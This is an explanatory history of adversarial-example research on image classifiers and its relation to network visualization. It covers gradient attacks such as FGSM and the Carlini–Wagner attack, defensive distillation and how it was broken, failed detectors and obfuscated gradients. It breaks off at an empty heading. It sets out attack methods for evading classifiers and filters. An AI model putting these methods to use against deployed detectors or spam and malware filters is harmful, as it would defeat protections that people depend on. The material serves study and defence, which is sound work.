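# How adversarial robustness and neural network visualization separated after 2015, and how they were reconnected

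## One calculation with two uses: adversarial examples and visualization up to 2015

Adversarial robustness research in machine learning studies inputs deliberately altered to make a model err, and ways to make models harder to fool. Neural network visualization means making pictures of what a trained network responds to, so that people can understand how it produces its outputs. Both took their modern form between 2013 and 2015, in work on image classifiers, and some of the same researchers contributed to both. Fooling a classifier and picturing what it had learned required the same calculation, and papers often reported the two together. After 2015 the two fields separated. Robustness researchers began to work as computer security researchers do, with one group proposing a defence and another breaking it, while most visualization researchers turned to marking which pixels had mattered to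 a particular decision. Later work on the internals of networks has partly reconnected the fields.

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "ostrich" or "school bus". A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and researchers usually call that probability the classifier's confidence. Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers in the layer below and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, typically a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The part of a layer that computes one sum and applies the function to it is called a unit, and its output for a given image is its activation. Training sets the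 weights. Two collections of training images recur in this section. MNIST has 60,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits, and ImageNet's competition set has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers most often studied AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

### The input gradient

Backpropagation computes the derivative of a network's error with respect to each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The training program uses these derivatives to adjust the weights. Continuing the same calculation back to the pixels gives the input gradient, the derivative of a class score, or of the training loss, with respect to every pixel value. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has three colour values per pixel, so its input gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers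 with the same layout as the picture.

Researchers can display that list as an image, called a saliency map, to show which pixels the score is most sensitive to. They can also start from a blank or random image and repeatedly move it along the gradient of a unit's activation to produce a feature visualization, an image that strongly excites the unit. If they instead move a real photograph slightly in a direction that raises the score of a wrong class or lowers the score of the right one, they get an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it although a person would still label it correctly.

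The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products:

S(x) = w · x + b

Here the input gradient is simply w for every image. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average absolute weight is 0.01, and an attacker can change each value by at most 2/255, or two steps on the 256-level brightness scale of ordinary image files. To increase the score most, the attacker raises every pixel value that has a positive weight and lowers every one that has a negative weight. Together, these changes raise the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 11.8. After the softmax, this increases the class's probability relative to that of a rival class with an unchanged score by a factor of more than 130,000. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its contributions to the score mostly cancel. If all the weights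 have the same absolute size, the noise typically shifts the score by about 0.03.

The weights of this classifier are also its saliency map, which researchers usually draw using only the absolute value of each weight. The attack uses only the sign.

The limit of 2/255 is a perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. The change is measured by a norm, a rule that assigns one number to the size of a whole list of changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, here about 0.008. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, here about 3.0, because 150,528 small changes add up. The choice of norm alters the attack. Under an L2 budget, the most damaging change to a linear classifier's input is proportional to the weights w, so the perturbation, magnified for display, is a picture of the weights. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning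 in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists one-step attacks that differ only in the norm they use to scale the gradient. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the documentation of a software package for attacks, states that a larger budget fools the model more often but makes the change easier for a person to notice.

In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes the score only near the image where it is computed. Researchers came to disagree about how far from that image the description holds.

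### Deconvolutional networks, class images and saliency maps

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had already used gradient ascent on pixels in 2009 to find images that excited chosen units, in networks trained without labels. Researchers applied the method to large ImageNet classifiers in late 2013. Around the same time, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, proposed a rival method, the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs a trained classifier's layers in reverse. They fed an image through the classifier, chose one activation in one layer, set every other activation in that layer to zero and passed the result back down to the pixels. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and discards its position, so they recorded those positions on the way up and used them to put values back in place on the way down. They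 then set negative values to zero, applied the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally, and repeated the procedure for the layer beneath. The output resembles a small piece of the original image, with emphasis on the structures that caused the activation.

For each filter, they showed the nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation set. The nine image patches for one fifth-layer filter had little visibly in common, but the deconvnet pictures showed that the filter was responding to grass in the background. The pictures also showed two problems in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies but little in between, and its second layer had artefacts caused by moving the first-layer filters four pixels at a time. Smaller filters and a step of two pixels reduced the top-5 error (the share of images whose true class is not among the five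 highest-scoring classes) from 18.2% to 16.5%.

Zeiler and Fergus checked their visualizations by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the classifier's output at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and for some positions the prediction became "tennis ball", which was also in the photograph. They concluded that the learned features were far from random or uninterpretable. The occlusion test and the improved network gave this conclusion more support than most visualizations of the period had. According to a later survey, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a major limitation of the whole approach was that its interpretations were subjective and typically rested on the authors' own visual inspection.

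Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, dispensed with the reversed network and used the input gradient directly. To picture a whole class, they looked for the image I that maximizes

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the score of class c and the second term penalizes large pixel values. They held the weights fixed, started from an all-zero image and let backpropagation change the pixels. The results contained several recognizable aspects of an object at once. Two choices helped. One was the penalty. The other was to climb the raw score rather than the softmax probability, since an image can gain probability merely by lowering the scores of other classes. When they tried climbing the probability, the pictures were less clear.

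For a single photograph, Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of the class score once, took absolute values, and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. In a linear classifier, the sizes of the weights give the importance of the pixels. They extended this reasoning to deep networks with a first-order Taylor expansion, the best linear approximation to the score around the given image. They also described the map as marking the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", which are also the pixels an attacker should change. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, and the evidence partly supported them. Using the maps to seed a segmentation program, they entered the 2013 ImageNet localization contest and reached a top-5 error of 46.4%, although their network was trained without labels for object position. The winner, which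 was trained with such labels, reached 29.9%.

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet performs nearly the same calculation as backpropagation. The steps for filters and max pooling are identical, and only the rectifier step differs. Backpropagation passes the signal down where the rectifier's input was positive on the forward pass, while the deconvnet passes it down where the descending signal is itself positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) applied the deconvnet to a network without max pooling and found that for higher layers it no longer produced sharp, recognizable structure. Part of the apparent sharpness of deconvnet pictures therefore probably came from the recorded pooling positions, which depend on the particular photograph.

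### Two findings in one paper

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". The first version appeared on 21 December 2013, in the same month as the class images and saliency maps. The paper begins by criticizing the visualization methods that two of its seven authors, Erhan and Fergus, had helped build.

For an image x, the activations of one layer form a list of numbers φ(x), one per unit. The usual way to interpret a unit was to find the images that activated it most and ask what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this for an MNIST network and AlexNet, then repeated it with a random direction v in place of the unit, ranking images by φ(x) · v, an arbitrary mixture of all the activations in the layer. The random directions produced groups of images that looked just as coherent. In AlexNet, the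 top images for one unit showed white flowers, and those for one random direction showed white dogs. They inferred that the space of activations as a whole, rather than the individual units, carries the meaning in the higher layers. If so, a gallery with one picture per unit might describe each unit accurately and still divide up what the network has learned in an arbitrary way.

*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* relied on visual inspection to compare units with random directions, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi questioned this evidence within a year. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon, he pointed out that people readily find a theme in random lists of words. To judge whether units or random directions are meaningful, one would first need to know how much meaning people read into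 a random handful of training images. His objection weakens the older claim that units are meaningful as much as it weakens the paper's criticism of that claim. Later measurements favoured units to some degree. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites work that found that unit directions match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. The strong claim of no difference therefore looks wrong, but this is only weak evidence that units are special, since some other set of directions could match concepts better still. Superposition, a later hypothesis that networks use overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, offers an explanation for both the paper's finding about units and its discovery of adversarial examples.

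The other finding concerned small changes to the input. Szegedy and colleagues took an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label l, and sought the change r that solves

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

where f is the classifier's prediction. Since an exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network, they minimized a sum of two terms, the size of r multiplied by a constant c and the loss for the label l. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that works from gradients, and searched over c for a value at which the altered image received the label l. It succeeded on every network they tried. A set of photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly all became "ostrich", with alterations too slight to see.

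The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, adversarial distortions with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits almost unreadable, left it at 51%.

The errors also carried over to other networks, which researchers call transfer. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half. They trained two networks with different architectures on one half and a third network, with the same architecture as the first, on the other half. They then made adversarial digits to fool the first network and tested all three networks on them. The figures are error rates.

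| Change to the digits | Network attacked | Different architecture, same data | Same architecture, other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, average size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same adversarial changes, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

An adversarial change just large enough to fool its target transfers only modestly, and a network trained on different data makes little more than twice as many errors under it as under noise. Enlarging the change in the same direction makes transfer common. In a companion test across six classifiers trained on the full set, some of the apparent transfer reflected poor baseline accuracy. One heavily regularized linear model misclassified 22.7% of the digits built against another linear model, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered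 training digits. Digits built against the heavily regularized model, at the larger average distortion of 0.14, fooled two small networks with hidden layers on 48.1% and 47% of attempts. Poor baseline accuracy cannot explain those errors, because both networks had learned the training set without error.

The transfer result was the bigger problem for visualization. Separately trained networks shared some of their failures, so they had evidently learned something in common that people could not see in the images. If each network had failed in its own way, researchers could have dismissed the failures as accidents of training and left them out of any picture of a class.

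### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Earlier explanations had held that deep networks are so nonlinear that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered among correctly classified images. The paper's derivation generalizes the arithmetic of the linear classifier above. If the weights have average size m, the input has n values and each may change by ε, the score can move by ε·m·n, so the possible change in score grows with the number of pixels even when the limit per pixel stays fixed. Deep networks use rectifiers and similar components that keep them close to linear because linear behaviour makes training easier, so the argument should apply to them as well.

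It also yields an attack that needs no optimizer. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the image once, and adds

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

to the image. The cost is one backward pass, the same as for a saliency map of the kind Simonyan and colleagues drew, although they differentiated a class score and not the loss. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised the error of a maxout network (a type built from piecewise linear units) to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A quarter of the brightness range is far from invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the budget on the ground that MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink", so that people read the altered digits without difficulty. On an ImageNet photograph they used 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

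The linear account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction of a step matters most, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and a step that works against one network will probably work against another with similar weights. To support this, Goodfellow and colleagues compared different models' mistakes on digits altered to fool a maxout network. When a plain linear classifier and the maxout network both erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only near stored examples and is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis left some shared mistakes unexplained.

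Later evidence contradicts the strict form of the hypothesis, in which the network is a single linear function over the whole attack step. A network of rectifiers divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed where the boundaries fall along a line between two inputs. It found that an image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses significantly more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper presented this as a falsification of the linear explanation's basic assumption. The finding rules out the strict form, but it is less clear whether it rules out the weaker idea that the network is approximately linear, since the function may bend only a little at each boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues had already plotted the class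 scores along an attack direction and described them as piecewise linear. Their argument needs many small pushes to keep adding up, and the success of a one-step attack is evidence that they often do.

In one of two experiments that bear directly on visualization, they trained logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the digits before the attack and 99% after it. They printed the weights as a picture next to the attack, which is the sign of those weights, and remarked that a person would not readily connect the attack with the difference between a 3 and a 7. The weights are the entire model apart from one constant, so the picture describes the classifier exactly and for every input, but people still cannot readily interpret it.

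In the other experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training: they trained a maxout network on equal parts ordinary and adversarial digits, generating new attacks against it as it learned. The network's error under the fast gradient sign method was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of model without adversarial training. Training on random noise of the same strength gave little or no protection, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions. They also described the adversarially trained network's weights as significantly more localized and interpretable. If this holds generally, gradients are unreadable because of how people train networks, and defending a network against attacks also produces clearer pictures. The evidence in 2014 was one sentence and a pair of filter displays from MNIST, again judged by eye.

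### Fooling images

A class image is supposed to show what a class looks like to the network. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network would assign to a class with high confidence. They had hoped for recognizable pictures, but most of the images they found were unrecognizable to people. Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly mutates the highest-scoring image for each class and keeps the improvements. Mutating individual pixels produced images resembling television static. Mutating a small program that paints regular patterns produced stripes, grids and repeated shapes. After 5,000 generations, a network similar to AlexNet had a median confidence of 88.11% in these patterns, about the same as for natural photographs. For many of them, its confidence exceeded 99.99%.

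Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the gradient ascent of Simonyan and colleagues, who had not reported how confident the network was in their class images. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and increased the softmax probability of the class until it reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Adding a penalty like the one Simonyan and colleagues had used made the images easier to recognize but slightly lowered the network's confidence. The dog faces and fox ears in the original class images therefore came from both the network and the penalty, and the network does not necessarily give a higher score to an image that looks more like the object.

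In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took a single gradient step towards a chosen class. The resulting images fooled a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, in 75.3% of attempts on average. The researchers concluded that the rich geometry of the evolved images came from the search procedure, since images without structure could cause the same errors.

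That is true of what suffices to fool a network, but the evolved patterns did contain information about the classes. The image for "starfish" combined the blue of water with the orange of the animal, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some copies of a repeated element, confidence usually fell a little, which suggested to them that the network's output depended on the number of parts and only slightly on their arrangement. The patterns also fooled other networks. A second network with the same architecture but different random starting weights gave the evolved images the same top label 64.4% of the time, and AlexNet did so for 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, which has a quite different design. With 1,000 possible classes, this much agreement means that the search had found features common to several networks.

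Shalizi compared the results in his notes. Szegedy and colleagues had found changes that people could not see but that altered the network's answer, while Nguyen and colleagues had found changes that looked enormous to people but did not alter it. Both results show that the network's boundaries between classes differ from people's. In adjoining paragraphs, Nguyen and colleagues described two uses for their evolutionary method. It could be a new way to visualize learned features, with the variety of images for one class indicating the variety of features behind it. It could also help someone defeat a security camera that relies on face recognition, or mislead an image search engine with a background pattern that no visitor would notice.

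## Defensive distillation and its defeat: robustness becomes a security problem, 2015 to 2017

Researchers at first gave two reasons for studying adversarial examples. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for the website KDnuggets that followed his 2014 paper, Goodfellow wrote that overcoming them could both prevent security problems and give learning algorithms "a more accurate understanding of the tasks they solve". His example of a real adversary was a spammer. He also noted that training on adversarial digits had reduced errors on ordinary ones, and he discussed fooling images as part of the same problem.

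In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (November 2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues focused on security. They imagined an attacker who alters a car's body so that a driverless vehicle fails to recognize it, or retouches the digits on a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. They listed what a defence must do, and left out the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues as "irrelevant to security", since a person would notice them. That is reasonable for defending a system, but it sets aside what the images reveal about a network. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes what followed as a "fierce battle" between proponents of attacks and of defences.

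### Threat models from spam and malware filtering

Computer security researchers had been fooling classifiers for a decade by then. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed how to trick linear spam filters. Such a filter gives every word a weight and adds up the weights. The spammer misspells the words that most strongly indicate spam and inserts words typical of legitimate mail. Starting with the largest weights keeps the number of changes small, so the advertisement stays readable and can still sell something. The attack on a linear image classifier uses the same arithmetic, with pixels in place of words.

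Spammers and filter designers then adapted to each other. In 2005 spammers put their text inside attached images. Designers responded by extracting the text, and spammers then covered the images with noise. Biggio and Roli recommend that designers simulate attacks before releasing a system. This requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the trained weights. A gray-box attacker typically knows the kind of classifier and its input features but must train a substitute on similar data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers, although Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows what task the system performs.

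Security researchers test against a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights, because the result indicates how bad the damage could get. Few real attackers have the weights, but both Papernot and colleagues and their later critics noted that adversarial examples transfer between networks. An attacker without the weights can therefore build a substitute model, craft adversarial examples on it, and use them against the original.

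How robust a classifier appears depends on the attack used to test it. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files when the classifier was nonlinear, which they credited to the nonlinearity. Biggio and colleagues suspected that the attack suited only linear classifiers. They followed the gradient of the nonlinear classifier and evaded both support vector machines (a common type of classifier) and neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

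Biggio's group and Szegedy's group found gradient-based attacks independently and for different reasons. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues "were trying to interpret and visualize" what networks had learned. Szegedy's group expected their search to produce visible changes, such as a different background or a reshaped object. Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history because they claim priority for their own line of work, but they cite a talk by Goodfellow, a co-author of the Szegedy paper, for the same account.

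### How defensive distillation works

Hinton and colleagues had devised distillation to compress networks, by training a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure to make the second one harder to fool. It depends on a temperature T in the softmax:

F_i(x) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The z values are the logits, the class scores that enter the softmax, and F_i is the probability of class i. Ordinary classifiers use a temperature of T = 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the highest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1 and 0.11 at T = 40, close to the minimum of 0.1 for ten classes.

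The defender first trains a network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels, then runs every training image through it and records the full list of probabilities as a "soft label". A badly written 7 might receive 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture on these soft labels at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before using it.

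Papernot and colleagues reasoned that ordinary labels push a network into overconfidence, while soft labels carry information about which classes resemble each other. They therefore expected the second network's output to change more smoothly around the training images. They also derived that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the derivative of every output probability with respect to every pixel. To explain why the lower sensitivity would persist when the temperature returned to 1, they suggested that training had already encoded it in the weights, but said that this intuition needed further formal analysis.

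To test the defence, they used their own attack, which ranks pixels by a saliency map. For each pixel, the map combines two gradients, which measure how much a change would raise the target class's output and how much it would lower the other classes' outputs. The attack sets the highest-ranked pixels to a fixed extreme value and repeats until the label switches or it has altered 112 input values, about one in seven on MNIST. Simonyan and colleagues had drawn saliency maps for people to look at, whereas this attack used one to choose which pixels to change.

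Papernot and colleagues took 100 images from each dataset and tried to alter each image so that the network would misclassify it as each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The figures are the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

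Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, might still succeed. But they claimed that the defence "does not start an arms race", because existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model and knowing about the defence would give an attacker no obvious way to exploit it.

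### Why the gradients vanished

Nine months later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traced the defence's success to the change of temperature. Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100 before the softmax. Training still pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the defender resets the temperature to 1, the softmax receives these large logits undivided.

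Suppose the correct class leads a rival by 5 in an ordinary network's logits. The rival's probability is then e⁻⁵ times the correct class's, or about 0.7% of it. With logits 100 times larger, the lead is 500 and the ratio is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit numbers used in these experiments cannot represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both the rival's probability and the gradient to zero. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in.

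Papernot and colleagues had seen this effect and interpreted it as smoothness. At T = 100, the average gradient size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. But multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change their order, so every image keeps its label, including every adversarial example. Tiny gradients of this kind are therefore not evidence that a network is harder to fool.

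If the attacker divides the logits by T before computing the loss, the gradients return, and the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues should work again. Distillation still resisted the fast gradient sign method after this division, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why. A version of the saliency-map attack that used the logits directly failed because it gave changes in the logits of very unlikely classes as much weight as changes in those of the leading classes. The larger logits made this flaw worse.

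### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also designed stronger attacks, one for each of three norms. The third norm, L0, counts the pixels changed. For an image x and a chosen wrong class t, the L2 attack seeks the change δ that solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

where Z_i is the logit of class i. With κ set to 0, f is positive while some other class leads and becomes zero once t catches up, after which the optimizer only has to make the change smaller. A binary search finds a suitable constant c. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh w + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value.

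Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and found that the worst, the cross-entropy loss, required changes three times as large as the best. It had also been the most common choice in earlier attacks. To explain its poor performance, they followed the network's output along a straight line from an image to its adversarial counterpart. The target's logit rises almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, which supports the weaker form of the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed. The target's probability stays near zero for much of the way and then climbs steeply, so a value of c large enough to get the search moving where the probability is flat is far too large where it is steep. A difference between logits has no such flat stretch, and if distillation multiplies it by 100, the search can compensate with a smaller c. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which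 presents a later method of detecting adversarial examples, also attributes the attack's success against defensive distillation to its use of logits.

Carlini and Wagner reimplemented the defence at T = 100. Their attacks succeeded on every image, under all three norms and on both datasets. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Norm and dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
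|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed), MNIST | 16 | 19 |
| L0 (pixels changed), CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 |
| L2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L-infinity distances to adversarial examples rose by about four-fifths. But an L2 change of 0.60, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is less than three steps per value on the 256-level brightness scale, so the distilled network was still easy to fool. The temperature experiment is stronger evidence. On MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the saliency-map attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. But the average distance to the adversarial examples found by the new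 L2 attack had no relation to temperature (a correlation of −0.05), so raising the temperature had disabled one attack without moving the adversarial examples much farther away.

Carlini and Wagner then broke the defence a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with κ set above zero, so the search continued until the wrong class led by a wide margin. At κ = 40, all the resulting images also fooled the distilled network. Biggio and Roli connect this kind of attack, which uses a substitute model, to their group's 2013 work.

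Carlini and Wagner's paper includes a small experiment relevant to visualization, although they presented it as a test of their attack's strength. They started from an all-black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each digit. An earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues had produced clearly recognizable shapes of 0, 2, 3 and 5. With the stronger attack, none of the digits was recognizable. Nguyen and colleagues had likewise found that adding a penalty made class images easier to recognize but slightly lowered the network's confidence. A better optimizer therefore produced stronger attacks but, without some further constraint, less recognizable images.

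Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence test it with a powerful attack and show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network do not transfer to it. A successful attack sets an upper limit on a network's robustness, but an attack may fail only because it is weak. Papernot and colleagues later published an extension of defensive distillation that addressed the numerical instabilities. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that the original defence can be seen as gradient masking. In 2018, researchers extended this diagnosis to many more defences.

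### Ten broken detectors

Some researchers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them instead of classifying them correctly. Goodfellow had called this approach unsatisfying in his post, because a spammer still gains if the system refuses to process a message. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detection schemes from seven papers published over the previous year. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know there was a detector. In the white-box setting, Carlini and Wagner broke all ten by choosing a suitable loss function for each. These were early examples of what researchers now call adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested.

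Each defeated detector assumed that some property separates adversarial examples from natural images. If an attacker can produce adversarial examples without that property, then it is a property of the earlier attack, not of adversarial examples in general. Carlini and Wagner drew this conclusion, and said one aim of their work was to better understand the space of adversarial examples.

The ten detectors failed against attackers who had seen them and could adjust, but they could still be useful against attackers who must settle on a method before the defender responds. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that images from such attackers follow a fixed pattern that a detector can learn. Gilmer and colleagues thought that clearer rules in each paper might have avoided the cycle of defences being claimed and then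 refuted.

### Criticism of small perturbation budgets

Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, mainly criticised the usual experimental setup for not resembling any real attack. In more than fifty papers on defences, the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may change it only within a small norm. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker would want to fool and would have to fool with changes people could not notice, but they found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want to see the match and will accept visible changes. Malware authors can rewrite or encrypt their code in any way that leaves it working. An attacker who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning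 and works in any light.

The usual norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change under any of them. Gilmer and colleagues quoted the distillation paper's phrase "slightly altering the car's body" as typical of the language that made subtle changes sound like a security risk.

One reply to this criticism is that small-norm perturbations are a minimal test. An attacker with more freedom can still make a small change, as Gilmer and colleagues observed when comparing strong and weak attackers, so a network that fails on tiny changes will also fail under any realistic threat model that allows them. Small perturbations also give researchers a precise problem for comparing defences. This reply justifies rejecting defences that fail the test, but not claiming that a defence which passes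 makes a product safer. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

The small perturbation budget came from earlier work that tried to understand networks. Biggio and Roli called the belief that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed a misconception about security, and traced it to the original aim of analysing how sensitive deep networks are. The smallest change is the right thing to look for when that is the aim. A real attacker would use all the change the situation allowed to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. Gilmer and colleagues limited their criticism to defence papers that claimed a security motive, and accepted that there may be good reasons unrelated to security for studying small perturbations.

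## The ICLR 2018 defences and obfuscated gradients

By the end of 2017, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it against iterative attacks that follow the gradient, and several new defences appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against a white-box attacker. They excluded two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's perturbation budget.

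An attacker can beat almost any defence by making larger changes to the input than its designers allowed for. Athalye and colleagues kept to the rules each paper had set, so their successful attacks showed that the original tests had been too weak.

### Shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients

Researchers already used the term "gradient masking" for any defence that leaves an attacker without useful gradients, such as defensive distillation. A network can learn to mask its gradients during training, but Athalye and colleagues used "obfuscated gradients" only for cases where the design of the defence makes masking inevitable. They found three causes of obfuscated gradients.

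Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because a defence includes a step with no useful derivative or because it is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount before classifying it. The gradient then differs between runs, and a single run gives a poor estimate of the direction that works on average. Vanishing or exploding gradients usually come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of these steps, so 100 steps that each halve the gradient shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰, and 100 steps that each double it enlarge it by the same factor.

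Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative attack. The iterative attack should be strictly stronger, so its search has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker has all the information that the black-box attacker has, and more.
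- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it entirely, so no classifier should survive.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Even 100,000 blind guesses within the budget should not do better than a working search.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate. It permits every change that the smaller budget permitted, along with many others.

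These signs do not catch every case, but they are easy to check. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues had already used similar reasoning in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) to challenge an earlier paper, which reported 70% accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. The earlier paper had tested its defence only against the fast gradient sign method.

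### Three ways to recover a useful gradient

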